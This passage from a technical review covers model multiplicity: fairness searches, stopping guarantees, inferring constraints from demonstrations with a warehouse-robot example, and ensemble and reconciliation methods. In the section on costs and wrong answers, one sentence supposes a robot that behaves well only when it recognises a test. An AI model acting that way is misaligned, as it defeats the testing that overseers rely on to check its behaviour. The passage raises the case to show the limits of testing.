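According to the published error rates, however, only two of the 18 alternatives kept both error rates at or below the original model's on the new data. The table compares the original model with the alternative for the three audits of logistic regression under standard conditions. Disparity here is the gap in false negative rates between men and women or, for FICO, between applicants with short and long credit records.

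| Dataset | Disparity, audit data | Disparity, new data | False negatives, new data | False positives, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 13.9% → 3.3% | 10.2% → 2.3% | 51.2% → 52.1% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German credit | 12.3% → 0% | 6.9% → 4.7% | 42.4% → 20.9% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| Income | 0.9% → 0% | 4.7% → 4.3% | 84.1% → 82.8% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

The FICO alternative greatly reduces the disparity but raises each kind of error by about one point, which a court might well consider acceptable. The German alternative approves 62.3% of people who would default, up from 34.4%, so no lender would accept it as equally good. The German search used 56 inputs and only about 200 records, so it could easily find a model that met the limits on those records by chance. An auditor who wants to claim that a better model exists should check its accuracy on new data as well as its disparity.

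### What does deliberate search gain?

A company might choose any accurate model in the hope of avoiding these problems. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) compares that approach with searching directly for the fairest model in the Rashomon set.

A model here is a list of yes-or-no answers, one for each person in the data, so N people give 2ᴺ possible models. Suppose p is the probability that a person's correct answer is "yes". The most accurate model answers "yes" whenever p is above 0.5. Changing one of its answers adds |2p − 1| expected errors, which is 0.1 for someone with p = 0.55 and 0.8 for someone with p = 0.9. With 1,000 people and a tolerance of half a percentage point, a model can make up to five more expected errors than the most accurate one, which allows 50 changed answers if everyone affected has p = 0.55 but only six if they have p = 0.9.

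This makes it cheap to equalise the rates at which two groups receive a "yes". The algorithm does the following:

1. Sort each group by how close its members are to p = 0.5.
2. In the group with more positive answers, change "yes" to "no" for the closest cases. In the other group, change "no" to "yes".
3. Find the number of changes in each group that reduces the gap most without exceeding the tolerance.

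Laufer and colleagues showed that finding the fairest model is computationally hard in general. For this measure of fairness, however, the algorithm takes little longer than sorting the records.

Dai and colleagues could remove the whole fairness gap on a German credit dataset and a health dataset while losing less than half a percentage point of accuracy. On Adult, an income dataset, removing it lowered accuracy by slightly more than two points. Models drawn at random from the same Rashomon sets were much less fair on average.

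Drawing many random models and keeping the fairest sometimes reduced disparity. On the German data, with a tolerance of two points, the fairest 2.5% of models had at least 46% less disparity than the most accurate model. Dai and colleagues suggest that a company could reach this level by taking the fairest of 40 random models. However, 40 draws have only about a 64% chance of including a model from the fairest 2.5%, and a 95% chance would take about 119 draws.

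These results probably overstate what a lender could achieve. Many of the 2ᴺ lists of answers don't match any model that normal training would produce. More importantly, the algorithm in effect uses different cutoffs for men and women, so a man and a woman with the same chance of repaying could get different answers. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that legal scholars disagree about how far a company may use protected characteristics to reduce disparities. A search that cannot use them this way may find much smaller gains.

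Removing a gap between groups can also spread uncertainty unevenly. At the point where the algorithm eliminated the gap on the German data, it had changed the answers for 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men. Random models with the same tolerance changed the answers for 6.2% of women and 5.1% of men. An auditor who looks only at the gap would miss this difference.

### When has a company searched enough?

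Critics of a duty to search point out that the search has no obvious end, because the next model might always be better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) offers a way to decide when to stop.

In this setup, a company repeatedly trains models with some randomness, such as a different random seed each time. It keeps only those accurate enough to use and records each one's disparity. It decides in advance how much a reduction in disparity is worth compared with the cost of training another model. The company can stop searching when the expected gain from one more model no longer justifies that cost.

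The expected gain is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. The company knows neither figure, so Hays and colleagues use an upper limit for each. Since disparity cannot fall below zero, the improvement is at most the current lowest disparity. After t models (for t above 1), the chance of beating the best is at most

1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

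δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee is wrong, for example 5%. The limit holds at every point in the search simultaneously, so a company can check the results after each model and stop at any time without invalidating the guarantee. The table applies the formula to a company whose best model so far has a disparity of 10 percentage points.

| Models trained | Highest chance that the next one is better | Highest expected gain, in points |
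|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 4.4 |
| 60 | 11% | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.12% | 0.012 |

Hays and colleagues tested the method on income, employment and mortgage data with three common kinds of model. The models' disparities often varied by about 20 percentage points, while their accuracies nearly always varied by less than five points. After about 60 models, the true expected gain from another model had fallen to hundredths of a percentage point in every case, and in several cases was tiny after fewer than ten.

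A company with 60 models and a best disparity of 10 points could guarantee only that the expected gain is below 1.1 points. The researchers could measure the true gain only because they had trained thousands of models for comparison. Hays and colleagues report that their method usually trains tens more models than necessary, and that it does worse with logistic regression and on the mortgage data.

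The extra training may add little cost. Hays and colleagues estimate that each of their models cost about $0.00004 to train, so 10,000 would cost 40 cents. Lenders' models use far more data and would cost more, and they warn that their results may not match industry practice. With more data, repeated training would probably also produce more similar models, leaving less to gain from the search.

When test data is limited, some models look fair only because of which people happened to be in the test. The guarantee then also requires assuming that this effect doesn't shrink as the search finds models with lower measured disparity.

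The more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers only the training procedure the company chose. A warehouse developer whose program breaks every tie in favour of "wet" could retrain it 10,000 times and correctly certify that another run is unlikely to help, without finding "person". In lending, a different set of inputs might reduce the disparity more than any number of new random seeds. Hays and colleagues suggest using the guarantee to decide when to stop retraining and change something else.

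The search record is useful to an auditor even without a guarantee. If a company stopped after five cheap models while the disparity was still falling quickly, that is evidence that it placed little value on reducing the disparity further.

### Are there better choices that no good model finds?

All these searches work only if the less harmful options are among the accurate models. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Allocation Multiplicity* that this condition can fail when there are fewer places than qualified people. If a company has ten jobs and 25 qualified applicants, it can fill the jobs with qualified people in 3,268,760 ways. The researchers use the term *allocation multiplicity* for cases with many equally useful selections. Accurate models tend to rank people similarly, so choosing the highest-ranked applicants may produce only a few of those selections.

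Jain and colleagues' case study uses artificial data closely modelled on the records of a large US hospital that had to choose patients for an extra-care programme. In the main version, the hospital has 250 places for 1,000 patients, about 320 of whom qualify because they will have at least two chronic illnesses in the coming year. The researchers generated near-best models in four ways: using different inputs, resampling the training data, changing the order of the data, and adjusting the weights of a neural network. Each method produced roughly 950 to 1,700 models.

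The researchers measured fairness by comparing how many chronic illnesses the selected Black and white patients had. A ratio above 1 means that the selected Black patients had more, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. The lowest ratio from any model was between 1.12 and 1.19, depending on the method, but an equally useful selection existed with a ratio of about 0.9. For each method, between 15% and 30% of the qualified patients were not selected by any of its models, so a hospital that switched between these models would still have left those patients out.

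The comparison is weaker evidence against searching for better models than it seems. To build the selection with a ratio of 0.9, Jain and colleagues used the patients' actual illnesses in the coming year, which no hospital could know when choosing. The selection also gives roughly 30 of its 250 places to patients who don't qualify, so that it matches the models' success rate of about 87%. A hospital that had this information would give all 250 places to patients who do qualify. The ratio of 0.9 therefore shows how much the models' predictions leave out, but not that the hospital had a fairer option.

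The four methods also generate models without trying to lower the ratio, and the researchers pick the fairest result only afterwards. Dai and colleagues found that this kind of sampling can be far less effective than searching for fairness directly, so a direct search might have found a ratio below 1.12. The shortfall also depends on the number of places. With 100 places instead of 250, the best model using different inputs reached 0.92, slightly below the 0.95 of the selection made with hindsight.

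A stronger argument concerns the patients whom no model selected. If the available inputs make a qualified patient look healthy, every accurate model may rank that patient low, and an auditor who compares only those models will then find none that helps. Jain and colleagues suggest collecting better information about such patients.

They also found that a hospital could go as far as the 10,000th selection on its model's list of recommendations while changing the share of qualified patients by only about one percentage point on average. The hospital wouldn't need hindsight to find these selections. But with 1,000 patients, 10,000 selections can differ only in which of a few people near the cutoff get a place, so they would do little for a qualified patient whom every model ranks near the bottom.

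## What would single out the intended rule set?

Someone trying to recover a demonstrator's constraint needs a reason to prefer one candidate when all of them fit. The candidate might be simpler than its rivals, be unlikely to fit by accident, agree with what experts know, or survive a new test.

### Counting rules and conditions

Most people would start with the simplest candidate. In the warehouse, three candidates tie with one rule each, and only "wet or person" needs two. Counting conditions also eliminates "wet and person", which has two, but "wet" and "person" still tie with one each.

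Even this tie depends on which columns the log has. Suppose the log instead records whether the floor is wet and whether there is a "mismatch", meaning that exactly one of the two hazards is present. It still contains the same information, because a reader can work out from these two columns whether a person was there.

| Candidate | With columns "wet" and "person" | With columns "wet" and "mismatch" |
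|---|---|---|
| wet | wet | wet |
| person | person | wet and no mismatch, or dry and mismatch |
| wet and person | wet and person | wet and no mismatch |
| wet or person | wet, or person | wet, or mismatch |

"Wet" is now the only candidate with a single condition, and "person" is the longest of the four. With columns for "person" and "mismatch", "person" would be the only one with a single condition and "wet" would be the longest.

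The philosopher Nelson Goodman made this point with the invented word "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but an emerald that nobody examines until after the date cannot be both. "Grue" sounds more complicated than "green" only to people who grew up with "green" and "blue". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colors, would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, the paradox means that learning from past cases requires distinguishing descriptions that people can extend to new cases from those they cannot.

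Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, considers several possible faults in "grue": it refers to a time, it is defined using other words, or it doesn't pick out a natural property. "Mismatch" refers to no time, and each set of columns can define the other, so only the last objection could exclude it. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, replies that Goodman's argument is undermined by the perfect symmetry it needs between the two vocabularies. A real warehouse would probably not be symmetrical. If the robot has a moisture sensor and a camera that detects people, but nothing that registers a mismatch directly, this hardware makes "person" more plausible than the rule's length in the last column suggests.

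### Simple and accurate, but not intended

Statistical learning theory does give a reason to prefer small classes of models. Suppose a class contains N functions, one of which is always right, and the observer sees n randomly chosen visits. The observer can be 95% sure that every function with a perfect record is wrong on at most 10% of future visits of the same kind if

n ≥ (ln N + ln 20) / 0.1

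This takes 86 visits with all 256 warehouse functions and 44 with only the four simple candidates. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) uses such guarantees to defend a preference for simpler classes. But the guarantees are relative to the chosen class, so prior knowledge limits how far an analyst should simplify. A sequel with the same main title, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026), extends the argument to methods that trade fit for simplicity, such as those that penalize length. It acknowledges that the same dependence on the chosen class makes it hard to justify a preference for simplicity without circular reasoning.

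The formula uses the number of functions, not their simplicity, so any four functions would need the same 44 visits, however convoluted they were. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes this point about a result by Blumer and colleagues, which readers sometimes take as proof that simple hypotheses are better. The guarantee also covers only visits like those in the sample, so it cannot separate "wet" from "person".

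Philosophers disagree about what justifies a preference for simplicity. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* defends learning methods that favour short hypotheses as a basis for practical algorithms, but does not treat shortness as evidence that a hypothesis is true.

Finding a simple, accurate model is also weak evidence that it is the intended one, because there may be several. For the FICO credit data, Rudin and colleagues present a decision tree with seven leaves that is right about 72% of the time, and a model that adds up separate scores for 11 inputs and is right 72.3% of the time. Both are short enough to read, but the tree works entirely through combinations of inputs, while the additive model uses no combinations.

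Noise is another reason for caution about preferring simpler rules. Semenova and colleagues argue that noise leads analysts to use simpler classes of models. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* notes that when there is noise, a model simpler than the true process may predict better on average. Suppose the warehouse constraint has an exception that matters on one visit in 100, and the robot makes a mistake on one visit in ten. A log of 50 visits would probably contain no example of the exception, or one that looks like a mistake. Dropping the exception would then be sensible for prediction, but the resulting rule would not be the intended constraint.

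### Simplicity and imperfect demonstrators

A stronger result concerns demonstrators who may be bad at getting what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) suppose that an observer already knows the demonstrator's whole policy π, meaning what it would do in every situation. The observer wants to split π into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and includes all the demonstrator's biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

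Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy π. To prove it, they choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Unless observers assume something about the planner, they cannot use behaviour to rule out any reward function.

An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Three trivial pairs do very well by this measure:

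- The planner always follows π, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the demonstrator does and 0 for anything else.
- The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the demonstrator does and 0 for anything else.

A short program can calculate the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward, and another can turn the policy into each trivial pair. If the simplest compatible pair takes 10,000 bits to describe and these conversions add at most 100, no trivial pair takes more than 10,100. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a short program, so a demonstrator who wants something and pursues it well is about as simple to describe as one who wants the opposite and pursues it badly.

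The warehouse has a similar problem. Suppose the robot stays out of occupied aisles, except wet ones at night. Its constraint might be to avoid any aisle with a person in it, and its sensor might fail on wet floors in the dark. Or the constraint might allow it to enter wet occupied aisles at night. Complete knowledge of the robot's behaviour would not settle which explanation is right, and the one without a faulty sensor is probably shorter.

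The proofs show that the trivial pairs are close to the simplest, but not that they are simpler than the intended pair. If the intended pair is the simplest at 10,000 bits, a strict preference for simplicity would still favour it over a trivial pair at 10,050. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the intended pair is much more complex, because human biases are intricate, people disagree about what is rational, and nobody has found a simple way to derive goals from behaviour. But even if the intended pair is complex, there may be nothing shorter that produces the same behaviour. If goals and biases cause what people do, describing them might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour.

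The argument may also prove too much. A physicist could "explain" the universe with a law stating that exactly the observed events occur, yet few scientists would conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* responds that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one people use to predict. Preferences differ because someone may act on them. An assistant trying to satisfy R will do the reverse of one trying to satisfy −R, even though both goals explain the same past behaviour.

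Armstrong and Mindermann's results also depend on vocabulary. They acknowledge that someone could invent a programming language in which the intended pair is written "0", so the results cover only languages in which the conversions are short. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, an auditor who assumes that the warehouse robot's mistakes are rare and random would conclude that its regular visits to wet, occupied aisles at night are allowed.

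### Would the pattern appear by chance?

Another way to choose is to ask how often behaviour that ignored a rule would comply with it anyway. Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, use this test to learn how people want objects arranged. Their formal language, PARCC, describes relations between classes of objects, such as "every can is east of every orange" or "every orange touches another orange to the north or south". The method has two stages:

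1. Search all the formulas that fit a template, from short to long. Keep those that hold in every demonstration, and skip any that a formula already on the list implies.
2. Make 100 reference arrangements by copying demonstrations and moving every object to a random place. Use them to estimate the chance that an object satisfies each formula by accident, then multiply this chance once for every relevant object in the demonstrations. Keep the formula if the result is below 5%.

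Suppose each of eight demonstrations has three relevant objects. If a randomly placed object satisfies a formula half the time, the chance that all 24 do is about 6 in 100 million, and the method keeps the formula. If a random object satisfies it 95% of the time, the chance is 29%, and the method discards it. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the objects are independent, which Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic.

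In a test of the method, 35 people first saw eight arrangements of coloured objects that all satisfied the same 12 formulas. Each person then made eight arrangements following whatever patterns they had noticed, described the patterns in words and, after an introduction to PARCC, wrote them as formulas.

| Source | Average number of the 12 formulas included | Share of people including each formula |
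|---|---|---|
| Inferred from the person's arrangements | 11.1 | 74–100% |
| Person's description in words | 7.3 | 3–94% |
| Person's own formulas | 3.4 | 0–86% |

The participants also rated two new computer-generated arrangements. They generally agreed that the one based on the inferred formulas matched their patterns but disagreed that the one based on their own formulas did.

These results show that demonstrations can contain much more of a pattern than people manage to write down, but they are less clear about what people intended. The method inferred each of the last three formulas for at least 74% of participants, but only 3% mentioned them in words. Participants may have followed these rules without being able to state them, or reproduced them by copying the examples. The test cannot distinguish these explanations because random placement is unlikely in both cases. It would also accept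 a habit as a rule if the demonstrator never broke it.

The comparison counts missing formulas but not extra ones. Extra formulas are a risk because the 5% limit applies to each formula separately. If the search covers 1,000 unintended formulas and each has a 1% chance of holding in every demonstration, about ten will pass.

In the warehouse, the test would remove trivial rules but could not choose between "wet" and "person". Suppose the robot has stayed out of aisles that were both wet and occupied on five visits, and a robot without constraints would stay out half the time. The chance of an unconstrained robot staying out all five times is about 3%, which supports "never enter a wet aisle" and "never enter an occupied aisle" equally. Cuellar and colleagues' method requires all the surviving formulas to hold together, so it would forbid any aisle that meets the condition "wet or person".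 The common preference for the smallest constraint would instead forbid only "wet and person".

### Letting experts choose

Rudin and colleagues propose having a program find all the near-best models and letting people who know the subject choose among them. Usually an expert who spots a flaw in a model has to wait while an analyst reformulates the problem and fits another one. If the whole set is available, the expert can immediately search it for a model without the flaw. The tool TimberTrek displays 1,365 near-best trees for COMPAS, and GAM Changer lets experts adjust the weights of an additive model directly.

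A warehouse engineer could filter the 16 perfect functions as follows:

| Requirement added | Functions left |
|---|---|
| Adding a hazard must never open a closed aisle | 16 |
| The shift must not matter | 4 |
| A person alone must close an aisle | 2 |
| Water alone must not close an aisle | 1 ("person") |

The first requirement eliminates no candidates, though it sounds informative. Only the other requirements narrow the candidates, and they come from the engineer rather than the log. If one of them is wrong, the filter will remove the intended constraint, and the remaining function will still fit every demonstration.

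We therefore need to know how well experts choose. In an interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity, and why we don't need black boxes* (2026), Rudin describes working with engineers on New York's power grid. A complex model recommended repairs that made no sense. When Rudin switched to simple models, the engineers could find problems in both the models and the data, and accuracy rose well above that of the complex model. This is encouraging evidence that experts can find errors, but because success was measured by accuracy, it doesn't show that they can identify the right model among several equally accurate ones.

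A direct test would use a rule the researchers already know. They would generate demonstrations from it, ask experts to choose among the candidates that fit, and score the choices on situations where the candidates disagree.

How to choose among the rule sets also depends on the purpose. Rudin and colleagues mainly want a good model to use, so an expert can reasonably pick the one that makes most sense. The same preference could mislead an auditor who wants to know what an existing robot does, because the robot may follow a rule that no sensible engineer would choose.

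Cuellar and colleagues' experiment suggests that it is better to ask experts to judge examples than rules. Participants wrote down few of their own rules but could tell when a finished arrangement didn't match their patterns. An engineer might similarly find it easier to judge a picture of a dry aisle with a person in it than to compare 16 written rules.

### Questions that split the candidates

Such a picture is a *query*, a question about a situation missing from the demonstrations. The *version space* is the set of candidates in the chosen class that agree with every answer so far. The warehouse's version space starts as the 16 perfect functions, which is also the Rashomon set at tolerance zero. Each new answer removes the candidates that predicted a different answer.

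If the observer is willing to assume that the shift doesn't matter, four candidates remain, and two questions separate them:

| Candidate | Wet, no person | Dry, person |
|---|---|---|
| wet | stay out | enter |
| person | enter | stay out |
| wet and person | enter | enter |
| wet or person | stay out | stay out |

Each candidate gives a different pair of answers. A single yes-or-no question cannot separate four candidates because it has only two possible answers. In general, k such answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ candidates. Without the assumption about the shift, the observer needs four questions, one for each situation missing from the log, to separate the 16 functions. Separating the roughly 2,135 distinct functions that McTavish and colleagues found for COMPAS would take at least 12 questions.

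Identifying the rule set can take far more questions when no question divides the candidates evenly. Suppose exactly one of a warehouse's 1,000 aisles is forbidden. If the robot tries one aisle per trip, each permitted aisle it enters eliminates only one candidate, so finding the forbidden aisle could take 999 trips.

Sometimes the observer doesn't need to identify the whole rule. A manager who is worried only about people in dry aisles can stop after asking about a dry, occupied aisle. Two candidate rules will remain whatever the answer is, but they will agree about such aisles.

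### Choosing the next demonstration

In continuous spaces, a query can be a request for a whole demonstration. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, choose where each demonstration starts and ends so that its path will reveal as much as possible about a forbidden region. They represent the unknown constraint with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty at every point. The algorithm repeats these steps:

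1. Find where the existing demonstrations press against a constraint, and fit the Gaussian process to those points and to the estimated direction of the boundary there.
2. Draw several possible constraints from the fitted model.
3. On the boundary of each one, find the point where the model is most uncertain.
4. Choose a start and a goal for which an efficient path would probably touch the real boundary near that point.
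5. Obtain the new demonstrations and add them to the data.

The researchers compared this with choosing starts and goals at random, then tested how accurately each method classified a large sample of points as safe or unsafe. The error counts below follow from the published accuracies.

| Simulated robot | Points tested | Errors with chosen demonstrations | Errors with random demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
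| Unicycle, first constraint | 2,500 | 1 | 53 |
| Unicycle, second constraint | 2,500 | 0 | 22 |
| Unicycle, third constraint | 2,500 | 11 | 127 |
| Quadcopter | 27,000 | about 219 | about 1,558 |

Choosing the demonstrations clearly helped, especially near the edges of obstacles. The method also made fewer errors on a real robot arm, but Qiu and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the arm because its seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

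The conditions were favourable because the simulated demonstrations came from an optimisation program, and the method was given the exact objective that program was minimising. People would be less precise. The method was also given the variables that the constraint depended on. If those variables were positions on the warehouse floor, the method could trace the edge of a forbidden area very accurately without showing whether the robot was avoiding the water or the person standing in it. Finding out would require moving the person or drying the floor, then checking whether the robot still avoided the area.

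### Asking the environment

A robot can also answer some questions by touch. In *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Li and Brock (2026) teach a robot arm tasks such as opening latches and turning keys from one human demonstration. A recorded movement can fit several physical constraints. For example, an object moving in a straight line might be in a groove, which allows only that line, or on a flat surface, which also allows sideways movement.

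The robot replays the demonstration and pushes in a direction where the explanations differ. It first classifies the movement as straight or rotating, with a threshold of 30°. For a straight movement, it pushes sideways along the possible surface, where resistance indicates a groove and free movement indicates a surface. For a rotation, it pushes towards or away from the centre, where resistance indicates a hinge. One push per movement is enough because only two explanations remain.

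After one demonstration on an orange insertion puzzle, the robot solved that puzzle and two others with different internal shapes in all 30 trials. A method that adapted and replayed the demonstrated path solved the orange puzzle in nine of ten trials but never solved the other two. On four kinds of latch, Li and Brock's robot succeeded in 39 of 40 trials, with an extra demonstration of how to grasp each new latch. These results are for the whole system, which also adjusts its movements to the forces it senses, so they don't show how much the pushing contributed.

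A robot's success at a task doesn't show that it inferred the right constraint. In a test with two drawers, the robot had to turn a handle before pulling, but the demonstrated rotation was so small that the system classified it as a straight movement. The robot still opened both drawers in all 20 trials, because its arm yielded to the handle and followed the handle's actual path.

### Costs, wrong answers and missing rules

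The most useful question may be the most expensive or dangerous to answer. Testing a dry, occupied aisle with a real person could injure someone. A dummy is safer, but the robot's camera may not treat it as a person. Asking the developer is easy, but only reveals what the developer believes the robot does. Testing a wet, empty aisle first is also easier, but doesn't remove the need for the more dangerous test, because two candidates remain after either result. Qiu and colleagues' method carries a similar risk, since some of the starting points it requests need only an estimated 30% chance of being safe.

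A strict version space discards every candidate that conflicts with an answer, so one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the intended constraint. Repeating each question reduces random mistakes but multiplies the number of questions. Lowering a candidate's probability after a conflicting answer is also safer than discarding it.

Repetition doesn't help when the same error occurs every time. An engineer who misunderstands the rule will give the same wrong answer at each meeting. A robot that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass any number of recognisable tests. Tests can catch such a robot only if they look like ordinary work, which is difficult to arrange when the situation being tested almost never occurs in ordinary work.

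The intended constraint may also lie outside the class that the observer considered. In the earlier example of the unrecorded load, the robot avoids people when carrying a heavy load and wet floors when carrying a light one. Suppose the observer happens to test the wet, empty aisle with a light load and the dry, occupied aisle with a heavy one. The robot stays out both times, so the observer concludes that the constraint is "wet or person". Later, with a light load, the robot drives into a dry aisle where somebody is standing.

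The two answers could not have shown the observer that a rule was missing, because every possible pair of answers matches one of the four candidates. Detecting a missing rule takes extra questions whose answers the surviving candidate already predicts. Li and Brock's robot makes this kind of check as it works. When it tried a second, taller door lock, it did not detect the change in contact that should occur when a key enters, so it stopped and asked for help. It failed in all 20 trials without help, succeeded in 15 of 20 after one human correction, and in all 20 after a second. The warehouse observer could repeat both tests while varying conditions the log doesn't record, such as the load, the robot's speed and the aisle. If the robot then enters an aisle it previously avoided, either it has made a mistake or the constraint depends on something unrecorded.

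## What can be done when the candidates cannot be separated?

The tests that would separate the candidates can be too slow, expensive or dangerous, but a robot at the end of an aisle still has to act. Suppose an engineer knows that the shift doesn't matter, which leaves four candidates: "wet", "person", "wet and person" and "wet or person". They agree about aisles that are dry and empty or wet and occupied. The table compares five ways to act in the four situations missing from the record.

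| Response | What it assumes | What the robot does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a vote | Most candidates are right more often than not | Nothing, because the vote is tied | The tie-break or the choice of voters decides |
| Reconcile the candidates | Somebody has seen what happens where they disagree | Nothing new, because nobody has | New data, and often a less readable rule |
| Obey all of them | The intended constraint is among them, and staying out is safe | Stays out | Detours and blocked routes |
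| Ask a person | The person is available and knows the answer | Waits | Time |
| Choose at random | Occasional mistakes are acceptable | Enters about half the time | Some violations |

### Voting and averaging

An *ensemble* combines several models, usually by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities. In a wet, empty aisle, "wet" and "wet or person" vote to stay out, while the other two vote to enter. In a dry, occupied aisle, "person" and "wet or person" vote to stay out, and the other two vote to enter. The vote is therefore tied two to two in every undemonstrated situation, by day and by night. All 16 perfect functions also tie, eight to eight.

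If a tie means "stay out", the ensemble behaves like "wet or person". If a tie means "enter", it behaves like "wet and person". The result depends just as much on which candidates vote. A length penalty that removes "wet or person" leaves three candidates, which vote two to one to enter a dry aisle with somebody in it. If rules can only require features to be present, nine functions fit, and they vote six to three to enter the disputed aisles by day and by the same margin to stay out at night. The record contains no evidence that the shift matters, and the votes differ because such rules can express "wet at night" but not "wet by day".

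Voting works better when models differ because of accidents in the training data. In *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) measured how often the predictions of two kinds of ensemble change when some training records are removed or resampled. *Subbagging* fits the same kind of model to many random subsets of the data and averages the results. A *Rashomon ensemble* takes a vote among near-best models. The study used roughly 5,000 decision trees and grouped those with similar predictions before the vote.

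On the FICO credit data, the average prediction changed in 4.1% of the altered datasets with a single tree and in 0.5% with either the Rashomon ensemble or subbagging. On artificial data designed to have many good models, the rate was 27.5% with a single tree, 8.0% with the Rashomon ensemble and 3.3% with subbagging. The Rashomon ensemble did better than subbagging on the least stable prediction, but the researchers found no dataset where it was clearly better overall.

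Ensembles can also make a stable model less stable. When Edelhertz and colleagues removed one record at a time, a single tree changed 0.2% of its predictions on average, while subbagging changed 1.3%, because its random choice of subsets adds variation. Subbagging was more stable when the data changed more, with 12.5% of predictions changing compared with 31.7% for the single tree.

Edelhertz and colleagues warn that a Rashomon set need not be diverse. The 5,497 near-best trees for the FICO data made only 347 different sets of predictions. The researchers also describe a case where two inputs are perfectly correlated and one good model relies on each. Averaging these models achieves nothing, because their predictions are identical. "Wet" and "person" are also perfectly correlated in the warehouse record. Before combining the trees' predictions by vote, the researchers keep only one tree from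 each group that makes identical predictions on the test data. If the test data came from the warehouse record, this step would remove all but one of the 16 functions, and the remaining function would determine the result in every disputed case.

In *A 6 or a 9?*, Zuin and Veloso (2025) train models on random subsets of the inputs, group them by their explanations, and combine contrasting ones in an ensemble. They report gains in AUC of up to about 0.20 when the Rashomon ratio is large. Their method would probably keep both a "wet" model and a "person" model. They also treat a nearly even vote as a sign that a case may be unlike the training data, which seems to be the most useful result of a vote in the warehouse. Agreement is less informative because all the models can be wrong together. A vote can also do worse than one of the models in it, as it did for Gross and colleagues' taxis at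 eight jobs.

### Correcting two models that disagree

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use disagreement to find and correct errors. Their algorithm, Reconcile, takes two models that predict probabilities and a set of cases with known outcomes:

1. Find the cases where the two probabilities differ by more than ε. If these are less than a share α of all cases, stop.
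2. Separate the cases where the first model gives the higher probability from those where the second does.
3. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with how often the outcome occurred. Pick the model and group with the largest squared error, after multiplying it by the group's share of all cases.
4. Shift that model's predictions for the whole group so that their average matches the outcomes, apart from a little rounding.
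5. Return to step 1.

Suppose two models agree on 800 of 1,000 people. For each of the other 200, model A predicts a 60% chance of reoffending and model B predicts 40%. Of those 200 people, 90 reoffend, which is 45%. Model A is off by 15 points and model B by 5, so the algorithm lowers A's predictions for this group to 45%. The models now differ by 5 points, which is close enough if ε is 10 points.

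At least one model must be wrong by ε/2 or more in each group, because their averages differ by more than ε. Correcting it lowers its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes. In the example, the score falls by 0.2 × 0.15² = 0.0045. Brier scores cannot go below zero, so the process must end. If the models start with scores B₁ and B₂, it takes at most

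(B₁ + B₂) × 16 / (αε²) rounds.

Roth and colleagues conclude that if two equally accurate models disagree substantially, at least one of them can be improved. Large Rashomon sets can still exist, because they contain only models from a chosen class, such as short rule sets, and a corrected model may fall outside that class. Someone who wanted a readable rule may therefore end up with a rule and a list of adjustments to it.

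The algorithm also guarantees only that the models will agree, not that they will be correct. Roth and colleagues give the example of a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain, and another where a random half of all days were certain from the start to be rainy. No one could tell these worlds apart from a record of the weather. If two forecasters both say 50%, the algorithm has no disagreement to resolve, even in the second world, where the true chance each day is 0% or 100%.

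Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran the algorithm 4,517 times on pairs of models from five data sources, with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05. It always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit averaged about 2,800. Disagreement fell to zero in nearly every case, and the Brier scores improved.

They then combined larger collections by reconciling one model after another. The final model had a better Brier score than a majority vote or a random choice, but a worse one than plain averaging. It still performed well when the researchers replaced some of the models with random predictors, but two or three such replacements could badly damage a majority vote. The result also depended on the order of the models, which the analyst still has to choose arbitrarily. On the Adult income data, one order gave a final error of 0.146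 and another gave 0.155.

Two nearly equal probabilities can still fall on opposite sides of a cutoff. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) therefore extends the algorithm to look for cases where the models recommend different actions.

### Reconciling a whole set

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, propose three methods, which analysts can use separately or together:

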